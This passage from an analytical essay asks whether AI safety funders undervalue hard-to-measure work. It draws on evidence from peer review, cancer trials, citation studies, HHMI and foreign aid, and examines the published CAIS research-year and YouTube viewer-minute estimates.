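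Boudreau and colleagues could not randomise novelty, so this estimate depends on statistical controls for factors such as the applicant's record, the topic and the length of the proposal. They had those controls for only 689 of the 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. They also concede that highly novel ideas may be worse on average, in which case the reviewers would have been right.

In the earlier models, conceptual projects received noisier estimates but not lower ones. The medical reviewers gave very novel proposals lower scores and disagreed about them no more than about the others. If this penalty is a mistake, a funder can't remove it by averaging more reviewers, because they all err in the same direction.

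Novelty is also a rough proxy for being hard to measure. A new combination of two drugs may be easy to test, while an old question in philosophy can remain unsettled after decades of argument.

The same competition gave firmer evidence that reviewers score proposals lower when the work is close to their own expertise, because the researchers assigned proposals to reviewers at random. Reviewers whose expertise was closest gave scores about one point lower than those whose expertise was most distant, probably because specialists notice more flaws. An AI safety funder that sends conceptual proposals to specialists and proposals for training courses to generalists could unintentionally put the conceptual work at a disadvantage.

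### Six researchers value nine grants

Open Philanthropy made nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 in 2018. They included $1,135,000 for a class of AI fellows, $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety, and about $430,000 for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford University. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to estimate the counterfactual value of each grant relative to the others, rather than the value of the project it funded.

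The participants first estimated the value of grants using two methods. In one, they used an app to compare pairs of grants, estimating how many times more valuable one was than the other, and the app fitted a single scale to their answers. In the other, they sorted the grants into categories, compared each with a reference grant, and compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. Both methods produced 90% intervals, ranges that the participant thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

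Five people completed both methods, which gave 45 pairs of intervals. In 19 of those pairs, the same person's two intervals for the same grant did not overlap. This happened on six of the nine grants for one participant and on only one for another. Four of the five participants gave non-overlapping intervals for a $100,000 grant for machine learning security at Stanford, two for the Oxford grant, and one for the fellowship. Five people are too few to tell whether estimates are less stable for work that is hard to measure. But the results suggest that errors in such estimates are large, whatever the type of work, and that people underestimate them. Sempere also thought the intervals were generally too narrow.

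Each participant then looked at both sets of answers and gave a best guess. One assigned 71% of the value of all nine grants to the Oxford research and 21% to a scholarship for two students. That left about 8% for the other seven grants, including the fellowship and the retraining programme. This participant did not mark governance research down for being hard to measure.

But by 2022, some of its results had become visible. The Oxford group had become GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance, and Allan Dafoe, who had led the group, was head of long-term strategy and governance at the AI company DeepMind. A funder reading the application in 2018 could not have known that. The 71% therefore shows that experts can value governance research highly in retrospect, but it is weak evidence of how they would value it before any results were visible.

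About a month after the first estimates, most of the participants discussed the grants for an hour and then estimated again. This time their intervals mostly overlapped. For the Oxford grant, all six intervals included the values from 48 to 54, on a scale where the nine grants together were worth about 100. Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy, because people may have learned from each other or given way to social pressure. He had also given everyone a briefing that contained some of his own opinions, which could have made their estimates more similar.

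Sempere also tried a more explicit method on GovAI. He estimated a 12% chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would arrive before 2030, a 30% chance that it would arrive in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. He assumed that GovAI would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He reports that this reduces existential risk by 0.081 percentage points, but his inputs multiply to 0.162 points. When he used ranges instead of single numbers, he got 0.52 points.

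The five-point improvement matters most, and Sempere based it mainly on Dafoe's job. One commenter objected that the calculation left out bringing people into the field, which GovAI saw as its main contribution. Sempere prefers explicit estimates like this for important decisions because others can challenge the parts. Readers can do that here, but they could not have checked the 71% for arithmetic errors.

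### What a trained researcher is worth

In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to compare the value of different achievements. 61 people replied, and he kept 50 after excluding 11, mostly for failing a comprehension question. His unit of value was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. To convert this into money, he asked how many units it would be worth to give $1 million to a smart grantmaker with good values. The median answer implied $125,000 per researcher.

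Commenters worked out what the other median answers implied. Their figures give roughly these values:

| Achievement | Value in trained researchers | Value at $125,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One typical policy worker | 0.7 | $87,000 |
| One AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| One good explanatory video | 2 | $250,000 |
| One technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| One extraordinary policy worker | 15 | $1.9 million |
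| US AI policy better by five percentage points | 65 | $8.1 million |

A commenter who admitted to being biased found the last row extremely implausible, and could not see why anyone would be nearly indifferent between improving the US government's AI policy by 5% and having about 32 good videos. The US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies, has a $6 trillion budget and commands the world's most powerful military. The commenter concluded that the respondents greatly overrated the alignment community.

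Someone else replied that "5%" was very badly defined. If it meant a 5% increase in the government's competence on AI risk, which this person considered close to zero, then 32 videos might well achieve more. The survey had defined it as moving the likely quality of US policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes. After seeing that definition, the same person still leaned towards the videos, because they didn't expect outcomes within that range to differ much. Another commenter defended the price, arguing that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential, so $8 million might buy an improvement of that size.

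Alexander asked people to imagine that each achievement had already happened, so they did not have to work out whether a lobbying campaign had succeeded or whether to believe a grantee's report. The objection is therefore not clearly about measurability bias, even though a video is easier to count than a better policy. A low value for policy could come from people's views about what governments can do, or from the survey's wording or examples. One commenter thought the survey's ordinary policy worker was badly underqualified and its extraordinary one far overqualified.

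Respondents valued an extraordinary policy worker at more than seven good videos, so their answers don't match how easy the work is to count. Alexander compared respondents with policy experience to those with technical experience and found no interesting difference. He recommends treating the results as only a very rough starting point.

The cost of a researcher is just as easy to misread. One commenter said that adding a person to a MATS cohort cost about a quarter or a fifth of the $100,000 Alexander had rounded to. That lower figure may make training look less expensive than it is. Alexander had asked about a typical graduate, and the next person MATS admits may be less promising. Most participants have also spent dozens or hundreds of hours on material that somebody else paid for. The commenter replied that mentors choose people by different criteria, so an extra place doesn't just go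 to the next name on a single ranked list. Nobody in the exchange had data on how extra participants turn out.

### An experiment that would vary measurability

An experimenter could adapt Chang and colleagues' design for people who make AI safety grants. Each grantmaker would compare invented applications two at a time, one promising more output, such as graduates or papers, and the other addressing a problem that expert reviewers rated as more important. The first version of the experiment would give the output as a number and the rating in words, the second would do the reverse, and the third would use words for both. A key would show which number each description stood for, so that every version held the same information. If grantmakers picked the high-output project more often in the first version than in the third, the difference would be due to presenting the output as a number.

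If the first two versions differed by 15 percentage points, about as much as in the in-person charity experiment, the experimenter would need about 170 choices per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For three versions, 43 grantmakers could supply enough choices by judging 12 pairs each, though a few more grantmakers would be safer because one person's choices are not independent of each other.

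This would test only the effect of presentation. To test how grantmakers handle real differences in evidence, the experimenter could tell them how reliable each estimate is and design the task so that the correct answer can be calculated. With the averages, spreads and errors from the earlier example of a funder with 200 applications, a training project estimated at 14.6 and a conceptual project estimated at 30 both have an expected value of 14 after adjusting for noise.

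Grantmakers who weigh the evidence correctly should be indifferent between the training project and the conceptual one. A clear majority for the training project would show measurability bias, and one for the conceptual project would show that grantmakers trust noisy estimates too much. The instructions would have to specify that only the total value of many grants counts, since otherwise some people would choose the training project just because its value is more certain.

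The projects in such a test would be artificial, and no real application comes with a known error. A foundation could run a cruder trial on its own applications by removing the applicants' figures from a random half of the summaries its staff read first. It would learn whether the figures changed which projects passed this first review. To find out whether the figures improved the selection, it would have to fund some projects it would otherwise have rejected and wait for the results.

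## Evidence from science funding, drug development and foreign aid

AI safety funders don't yet have most of their results, but some older fields do. Researchers in those fields know how long cancer patients lived, which papers scientists still cited after 14 years, and how thousands of aid projects turned out. None of these measures captures all the good that was done, but researchers can use them to test whether favoring early, countable results has done harm.

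### Work whose results come late

A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug usually has to show that the drug helps patients live longer. This takes much less time if the patients are close to death. Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 are typical. A private firm paid for one in patients with advanced disease, which took three years. The other, paid for by the US National Cancer Institute, was in patients with early disease and took 18 years.

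Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, asked whether these delays push research away from early-stage cancer and prevention. They matched trials from a national registry covering 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage.

| Target of the trial | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Few (no exact figure) | 17,679 |
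| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer still in one place | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | 523 |

Across the 201 combinations, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 8.7% fewer trials. Differences in the number of patients did not explain the pattern.

Running fewer trials on early cancers could still be sensible, because these cancers may be harder to treat and a funder who cared only about patients would also prefer research that finishes sooner. To test this, Budish and colleagues compared private firms with public funders, who have no product to sell. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% and the number of privately funded trials by about 13%. Public funders also paid for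 essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. The comparison shows that firms avoid slow research more than public funders do, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret because public funders may have been deliberately funding trials that firms had passed over.

Their other comparison used blood cancers. Regulators often approve drugs for these cancers based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for survival, such as a return to normal blood cell counts. Among blood cancers, the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 60% to 112% more trials than other cancers, depending on the adjustment for patient numbers.

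Survival also improved more for blood cancers. Budish and colleagues estimate that if waits had been as short for other cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have lived a combined 890,000 or so more years. At $100,000 per year of life, that is worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion. They warn that this figure includes more than the cost of the firms' bias, because faster trials would have helped people with cancer even if firms had been perfectly patient.

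The estimate assumes that blood cancers would have followed the same path as other cancers if regulators had treated them alike. This has some support, since the two groups had similar numbers of trials where patients die quickly and a surrogate saves little time. But blood cancers with long survival could still be easier to treat for some biological reason.

This result complicates the complaint about measurability bias. Firms neglected work that took a long time to prove, but a good early measure appears to have closed the gap in investment. Cancer prevention fits this pattern. By the time of the study, US regulators had approved six drugs for preventing cancer, and each had relied either on a surrogate or on publicly funded trials. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, only had to show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the cancer.

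Early measures can also mislead, as citation counts do for unusual research. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) followed 1,056,936 papers for 14 years after their publication in 2001. It classed a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of papers contained any new pair, and the top 1% in each field counted as highly novel.

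Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited papers of their field and year. They were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited in the first three years after publication, but moved ahead from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to move ahead. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18% lower Impact Factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) than the journals that published comparable papers.

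A funder who judges researchers on two or three years of citations would therefore mark down some of the work most likely to matter later. Citation counts taken later favour novel papers, so the problem is the timing of the count. Novel papers' advantage is small in absolute terms. If 10 in every 1,000 ordinary papers become big hits, about 14 in every 1,000 highly novel ones do, so a funder who backed novelty for its own sake would still mostly fund papers that never become hits.

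Wang and colleagues studied papers, not funding decisions, so they show that a common indicator is biased but not how many grants it has misdirected. Their weakest assumption is that an unusual pair of journals marks a new idea. When novelty is measured by rare pairs of keywords instead, across more than ten million papers from 1999 to 2013, novel papers have a similar advantage, with about 50% higher odds of becoming big hits. But they also tend to appear in top journals, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. The finding about eventual hits therefore looks more reliable than the one about where novel papers appear.

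More novelty isn't always better. *Atypical combinations and scientific impact* (2013), an analysis of 17.9 million papers, found that the most influential work mostly combines earlier research in very conventional ways, with a few unusual combinations. Such papers were twice as likely to be highly cited.

### Freedom from short-term targets

A funder that accepts that early results mislead can give people more time and freedom. The best-known evidence on the effects of doing this comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research in the United States. In the early 1990s, HHMI appointed scientists for five years, was lenient at the first review, and phased out its support over two years if it didn't renew an appointment. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, was shorter, paid for a specified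 project, and could end abruptly if it wasn't renewed.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked under the NIH system. They weighted the comparison group so that its earlier record resembled that of the HHMI scientists. After their appointments, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations.

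They also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had written before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues read this as a sign that the scientists took more risks. The evidence for that is weak, because total output grew by about as much, so each paper was roughly as likely to flop as before. The rise in top papers is harder to explain by volume. Dividing the estimated growth factor for top papers by the one for all papers gives each paper about a 40% higher chance of reaching the top 1%.

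The comparison holds only if HHMI's selectors saw no promise beyond what the scientists' records showed, but spotting promise was their job. If they were good at it, some of the 96% difference would have appeared with NIH funding too. An HHMI appointment also brings more money and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from patience. HHMI still reviewed its scientists, but less often and with more tolerance for a bad start.

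Foreign aid allows a different test because the same agencies work in many countries and on many kinds of project. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, Honig (2018) collected success ratings, on a six-point scale, for more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies ran in 140 countries. He scored each agency's autonomy by combining how secure it was with its political overseers and how readily it gave up control over projects. He proposed that an agency that fears its parliament will set targets to produce numbers it can report, and that staff who have to meet targets can't react when circumstances change.

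One of his examples is a youth training project run with a ministry whose minister is about to lose his job. Someone working locally might hear a rumour of this early and start involving career officials instead. Staff at headquarters would not hear the rumour, and could not easily check it if they did.

All the agencies did worse in fragile countries, but the ones with less autonomy saw their ratings drop far more. The least autonomous agency's predicted rating was more than half a point lower in a country as fragile as Nigeria than in one as stable as Armenia, while the most autonomous agency's was 0.06 points lower.

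Agencies grade their own projects, and some may grade more generously than others, so Honig compared each agency only with itself. His results can therefore show which agency's ratings fell more in Nigeria, but not which agency did better there. The comparison fails if agencies with more autonomy grade more generously in difficult countries than they do elsewhere. He found the same pattern after accounting for whether staff or independent evaluators did the grading, which makes this problem less likely. But the study covered only nine agencies, and their autonomy was not randomly assigned. Other differences between them, such as staff quality, could matter more in fragile countries and produce the same result.

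Honig used interviews to compare two attempts to improve local government in South Africa in the mid-2000s, one by the US aid agency USAID and the other by DFID, then Britain's aid ministry. USAID sent trainers and counted the people who came to their sessions, which one person involved called counting "bums on seats". The sessions took place and the counts were accurate, but even people working on the project thought it was failing. DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on. Honig concludes that DFID's project did substantially better, though he says it was far from an overwhelming success.

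The benefit of autonomy also depends on the type of work. An earlier version of the analysis, *Navigation by Judgment* (2014), covered more than 14,000 projects and found the benefit mostly in work whose results are hard to specify in a contract, such as building an institution's skills, with little sign of it in road construction. An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review reports a similar difference within the transport sector, where field control has a clear advantage in projects to improve management but not in road building.

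Output targets sometimes work better than a more open-ended approach. Devpolicy's *New perspective on aid delivery* (2018), a review of Honig's book on the subject, describes two projects to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. USAID concentrated on delivering antiretroviral drugs, measured its output and was highly successful. DFID took a more open-ended approach in the same setting and failed because it did not focus on delivering something simple. This was the only case study in the book where output targets did so well, but it is an important exception because the link between the drug and the benefit was already known. Honig thinks autonomy may do net harm in the most predictable settings and on the most measurable tasks.

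Another possible remedy is to select people more carefully. *Choices, choices*, a commentary from the International Growth Centre, asks whether aid agencies should give their employees more autonomy or choose them better. The HHMI study raises the same question, since HHMI chose its scientists carefully before giving them autonomy.

### Which findings carry over to AI safety

Some AI safety research will take as long to validate as a cancer prevention drug, but its results may be needed sooner. People will still get cancer in 20 years, so a drug that takes that long to validate will still be useful. An alignment method could be worth nothing if it arrives after developers have built the systems it was meant for.

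Suppose a conceptual project needs nine years to produce results, and a funder sees a 60% chance that the decisive systems will arrive before then. If late results are worth nothing, the project keeps 40% of its value in expectation. A project that takes two years and has a 10% chance of being too late keeps 90%. The slower project must therefore be 2.25 times as valuable if finished in time to be worth the same money. A funder who requires it to be twice as valuable is, if anything, too generous to slow work, while one who requires it to be five times as valuable is biased against it. An outsider who sees only that a funder prefers quick projects can't tell which kind of funder it is. Budish and colleagues could compare firms with public funders. A similar comparison here would need a group of AI safety funders with the same expectations about AI progress but less need to show results.

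The size of the effect in cancer research does not carry over to AI safety funding. A drug patent usually runs for 20 years from filing, so a slow trial shortens the time in which the company can sell without competition. Budish and colleagues could not separate the effect of this lost time from the effect of impatience. AI safety foundations have no patent time to lose, so only the part caused by impatience would be relevant to them.

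Doctors trust blood counts as a surrogate endpoint because they could see that patients whose counts recovered tended to live longer. Nobody can similarly compare the number of course graduates with the number of AI catastrophes. Researchers could still check some early measures against smaller failures, for instance by seeing whether a test for deception predicts which AI systems later deceive their users. Such checks would be worth funding, although deciding whether the test would work on much more capable systems would still take judgement.

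A funding bias probably does more harm when there are few funders. Public money paid for some of the long cancer trials that firms avoided, and a scientist whom HHMI dropped could apply to the NIH. If the two or three largest AI safety funders all overlook the same kind of work, a researcher doing it may have nowhere else to go. This is not evidence that the funders have such a bias.

AI safety grantmakers may also have less of the problem that Honig describes. USAID's managers feared Congress, which they answered to, and could not verify what their field staff knew. An AI safety grantmaker who spends one donor's money and has known the applicant for years is more like DFID's advisers. The pressure to produce numbers is probably stronger in government programmes and in charities that raise money from strangers. But Honig notes that staff with more freedom are easier to capture and have more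 scope for prejudice. In a small field, the person best placed to judge an applicant may also be a friend.

His distinction between types of work seems to apply to AI safety better than his numbers do. Building relationships with officials is hard to verify, and an election can quickly undo it, so it resembles the projects where autonomy helped. Running an established course is more like building a road, at least once someone has shown that its graduates do useful work. Without that evidence, it may be more like USAID's training sessions in South Africa, where attendance was a very poor measure of whether local government had improved.

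The HHMI result applies most directly to researchers who already have a strong record, because even the study's comparison group consisted of prizewinners. It gives less support for granting newcomers five years of freedom, and many applicants in AI safety are newcomers.

AI safety is also too small a field for researchers to settle these questions by repeating the studies on its own data. At the rates in the citation example, 500 highly novel papers would produce about seven big hits and 500 ordinary papers would produce five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

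## What published AI safety estimates count and leave out

Nobody can yet check estimates of the value of AI safety work against final results, so estimators choose a unit they can use now and adjust it by judgement. Two groups have published enough of their workings for outsiders to see which benefits they counted, which they guessed and which they left at zero.

### Research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building nonprofit, published models of several programmes that bring people into AI safety research. The models use a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work on adversarial robustness, done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at peak productivity. Adversarial robustness means making AI systems hard to fool with specially designed inputs.

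CAIS converts all other research into this unit with three weights. Scientist-equivalence depends on the type of researcher. An hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's time counts as six minutes. Ability compares a person with the average researcher, and relevance compares a topic with adversarial robustness. The full calculation for one person is:

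QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

CAIS makes this calculation with and without the programme, then divides the difference in totals by the cost in millions of dollars. In its simplest example, a $100,000 programme persuades 100 scientists to spend 1% of their time on adversarial robustness for 60 years, instead of on work with no relevance to safety. Each contributes 0.6 QARYs, so the programme produces 60, or 600 per $1 million.

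| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Prize for research on power aversion (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize contest) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One talented scientist, funded for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
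| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

CAIS estimates that one scientist produces 84 "research years" in a single year. It assumes the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100, and small deductions for time and productivity reduce that to 84.

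The social event comes out about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas. It cost roughly $15 a head, which implies about 350 guests, so CAIS credits each guest with about five months of research. The calculation implies that attending raises the average relevance of a guest's later work by about 0.05. For a professor, that increase is worth 10 × 0.05 × 4.5, or about 2.2 QARYs, where 4.5 is the time-discounted total of an endless stream of research years.

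The event would still beat the funded scientist if the true shift were a hundredth of the assumed one, but the true shift could also be zero. CAIS describes most of the assumptions in its student models as second-hand guesses, made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. It recommends tracking what people work on before and after a programme, which would replace the most important guess with data. The figure of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million is also an average for one cheap event. CAIS warns that socials scale badly, so spending $1 million on them would not produce that many QARYs.

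Atlas does badly partly because its students are young. CAIS treats research done next year as 20% less valuable than research done now. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now, roughly when a student halfway through a degree would finish a PhD, is worth 0.8⁸, or 0.17, of a year done today. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because future researchers will have better AI systems to study, would value that same year at about 4.3 of today's. The last step of the calculation combines CAIS's discount with productivity and the chance of leaving AI, and it divides the social's score by about 14 and Atlas's by about 72.

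There are other reasons to distrust the Atlas figure. The fellowship also taught general reasoning skills, but CAIS counted only its effect on technical safety research. CAIS also had not discussed the estimate's inputs with the main organisers.

CAIS defends the discount on the grounds that new research topics often grow exponentially at first, so a topic that had started a year earlier might have 20% more researchers today. This is also an argument for preparatory work, but the unit captures little of that benefit. Someone who starts a topic gets credit for their own hours but not for the researchers who follow them, unless the modeller raises the relevance weight to allow for them. CAIS lists diffuse effects and interactions between programmes among the things its models ignore.

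The hypothetical prize shows how much a relevance weight can affect an estimate. CAIS based it on its Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to find hidden behaviour planted in AI systems, but with $15,000 less in awards and a new topic, power aversion, which means making AI systems less inclined to seek power. CAIS judged power aversion to be 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and trojans ten times as relevant. In the original contest, entrants' research starts with an average relevance of 5.05. Moving 2% of that research to a topic with relevance 10 raises the average by about 0.1, while moving 2% to a topic with relevance 100 raises it by about 1.9. This 19-fold difference accounts for nearly all of the rise from 26 QARYs for the original contest to 490 for the hypothetical one.

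The model therefore has no built-in preference for topics with easily measured results. It could also score the hypothetical two-year project to define what it means for an AI system to accept correction. Two average scientists working on that project for two years would count as about 3.2 years of research after the discount. The two researchers added to the field by the competing course would count as about 7.2 years if they start in a year and stay for their whole careers. Ignoring other adjustments, the conceptual project scores higher if its topic is more than about 2.2 times as relevant as theirs. CAIS's own relevance weights run from 0 to 100, so the modeller's opinion of the topic would determine which option scores higher.

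The CAIS framework leaves out work that is not research. CAIS states that it gives no value to the labour of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. A policy adviser who persuades a government to require safety tests, for example, produces zero quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

CAIS considered estimating reductions in existential risk instead, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). This would put the adviser and the scientist on one scale but require strong assumptions about how extra research changes the chance of catastrophe. Programme staff get faster feedback from counting participants and asking what they work on, and they can influence both the number and the work. CAIS suggests that modellers who need to compare research with other work could set a fixed exchange rate. The median answers in Scott Alexander's survey give a rough rate, valuing a typical policy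 worker at 0.7 of a trained researcher.

### Viewer-minutes

The other estimate, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025), came from Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through the funding platform Manifund, and Austin Chen, who works there. They set out to build a "GiveWell for AI safety" that would eventually compare training, policy work and research. They started with communications because its results are public, unlike those of much policy work, and easier to judge than those of technical research. They chose YouTube because its metrics were the easiest to gather.

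This is a reasonable way to try out a method, but it gives donors published numbers only for the work that was easiest to measure. In April 2026, someone in the thread under Trazzi's question about an AI safety GiveWell asked whether Manifund had published anything of the kind yet. Chen pointed to the YouTube estimate and said that Manifund had nothing similar in the pipeline.

The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM:

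QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and could reach a billion for an audience of only the US president. Qf is how well the video conveys its message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm is how much the donor agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. A donor who wants viewers to change careers, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as useful, would give a video calling for a pause a Qm of 0.5.

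Abramovitch and Austin found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. For comparison, they calculated that a donor could buy about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar with YouTube advertising, or 10 by paying people the world's average wage to watch.

For example, Abramovitch put the cost of Miles's own channel at $1 million and its viewing time at 31.6 million minutes, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. Multiplying 31.6 by Miles's overall weight of 12, which comes from the quality of his audience, gives about 380 QAVM per dollar.

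Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000. He also pointed out that the estimate left out his appearances on Computerphile, a computer science channel, which account for most of the time people spend watching him. He put the true total at 121 million to 144 million minutes and concluded that the estimate was 12.5 to 14.8 times too low.

Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the pay Miles gave up in years when he funded himself. Using that cost and Miles's minutes, the estimate is only about four times too low. Another commenter noted that some of the $300,000 had paid for projects other than videos, which would lower the cost further. But no version includes the cost of producing the Computerphile videos.

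The weight of 12 is based on a small survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and Miles was the first name everyone mentioned. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at a San Francisco workspace called Mox or at a local social event, and the other four already worked in AI safety. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes AI safety videos, objected that people think of Miles because he was the first to do it. A survey like this also misses viewers who never moved to San Francisco.

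Trazzi mainly objected to the estimate for his own TikTok clips. It gave them 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, which at a cost of $24,000 implies about 430,000 minutes. Trazzi counted 4.15 million, nearly ten times as many. Abramovitch replied that he had asked for minutes and received only views, so he had multiplied the views by an average clip length and an assumed share watched. Trazzi said Abramovitch had asked on the planned day of publication, while Trazzi was away from his computer, and that TikTok offers no easy way to get the total.

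Trazzi and Abramovitch also disagreed about the cost. Trazzi counted $8,000 for the four weeks that a grant had covered. Abramovitch counted 13 weeks at $2,000 each, the weekly rate in Trazzi's *Grow an AI Safety TikTok Channel*, because otherwise creators could look more cost-effective by not paying themselves. That rule is sensible, and Trazzi later used the $26,000 total.

| Inputs for the TikTok clips | Minutes per dollar | Quality weight | QAVM per dollar |
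|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 18 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Trazzi's minutes, Abramovitch's cost and weight | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| Trazzi's minutes and weight, Abramovitch's cost | 160 | 1.0 | 160 |

The clips go from nearly worthless to as valuable as a good channel. In multiplicative terms, about half of the change comes from a number that can be checked against TikTok's records, and the other half comes from the quality weight, which can't be. Trazzi first proposed a weight of 2, then halved it after a commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much of what they see.

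The estimate was wrong even where it relied on public data. For the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, it used the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel, which includes popular films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast alone. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used the whole channel and said the figure had a wide margin of error. If public view counts can be this far off, estimates of policy or conceptual work are unlikely to be more accurate.

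Abramovitch and Austin also left out future growth, although many creators asked them to include it, because they thought it would be too subjective and introduce a lot of bias. Liron Shapira, who hosts the AI debate show *Doom Debates*, objected that the same method would have ranked the chipmaker Nvidia low in its first year. Leaving growth out protects the estimate from creators' optimism, but it also treats growth as worth zero, as the funder in the earlier example did with unproven value. The list also left out channels that had not survived, which may matter just as much in the other direction. Jamie Harris, commenting on the post, noted that anyone judging whether to fund new channels must also count those that collapsed or never found an audience.

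### How the unit decides the ranking

When Michael Dickens re-ranked the same channels by views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips moved to first place. The table compares them with Miles's channel, using the inputs as first published.

| Unit (per dollar) | Robert Miles | Trazzi's TikTok clips |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 7 | 217 |
| Viewer-minutes | 32 | 18 |
| QAVM | 380 | 1.8 |

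The clips are about 30 times as cost-effective as Miles's channel when measured in views, but Miles's channel is about 200 times as cost-effective when measured in quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM). Abramovitch and Austin reported that short videos were not among the most cost-effective, but one commenter pointed out that this result follows almost directly from counting minutes.

Dickens argued that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch replied that nobody acts because of a video under a minute long, and that he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. Advertising prices offer some outside evidence. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, earned about $7 per 1,000 views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, so a video four times as long earned less than twice as much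 per view. But he also said that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips. Advertisers care about sales, so neither figure measures what a minute of viewing does for AI safety.

Another commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, rather than the malaria cases it prevents. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about threats to humanity, came closest in the discussion to measuring an effect. It surveyed people who had seen its media work and reported that 22% on average changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that the change lasted. This measure is closer to impact than viewer-minutes are, although it relies on self-reports.

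Trazzi wanted to count the actions viewers took. In a reply to Abramovitch and Austin, he pointed to a video by Siliconversations, a channel the original ranking did not include. The video had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails to elected representatives, or at least one for every 40 views. It was almost entirely about sending the email, which viewers could do in 17 seconds with a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. A video that ControlAI made with the much larger channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believed it had produced far fewer emails.

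He proposed multiplying views by the quality weights and by the number of successful actions per view. The views cancel out, because views multiplied by emails per view is the number of emails. A donor using this formula would pay for emails, weighted by who sent them, and nothing for a video that starts someone on a three-year path into research. Trazzi saw the problem and called a focus on immediate action a bit short-sighted. He suggested comparing only videos with the same purpose. That avoids the problem, but a funder with a single budget has to compare videos with different purposes.

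### Estimates from 2026

The most ambitious recent attempt covers policy work, training and theory in one table. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes running the company's AI forecaster on 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money in July 2026. For each proposal and each of three donation sizes, including zero, the forecaster estimated the probability that an outside actor would take a costly, publicly documented action based on the project's new work by the end of 2028. The difference between the forecasts is the estimated effect of the donation, and the zero-donation forecast allows for other donors funding the project instead.

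The table below gives six of the proposals, with a last column that divides the gain by the amount requested.

| Proposal and outcome forecast | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance if fully funded | Gain in points | Points per $1 million |
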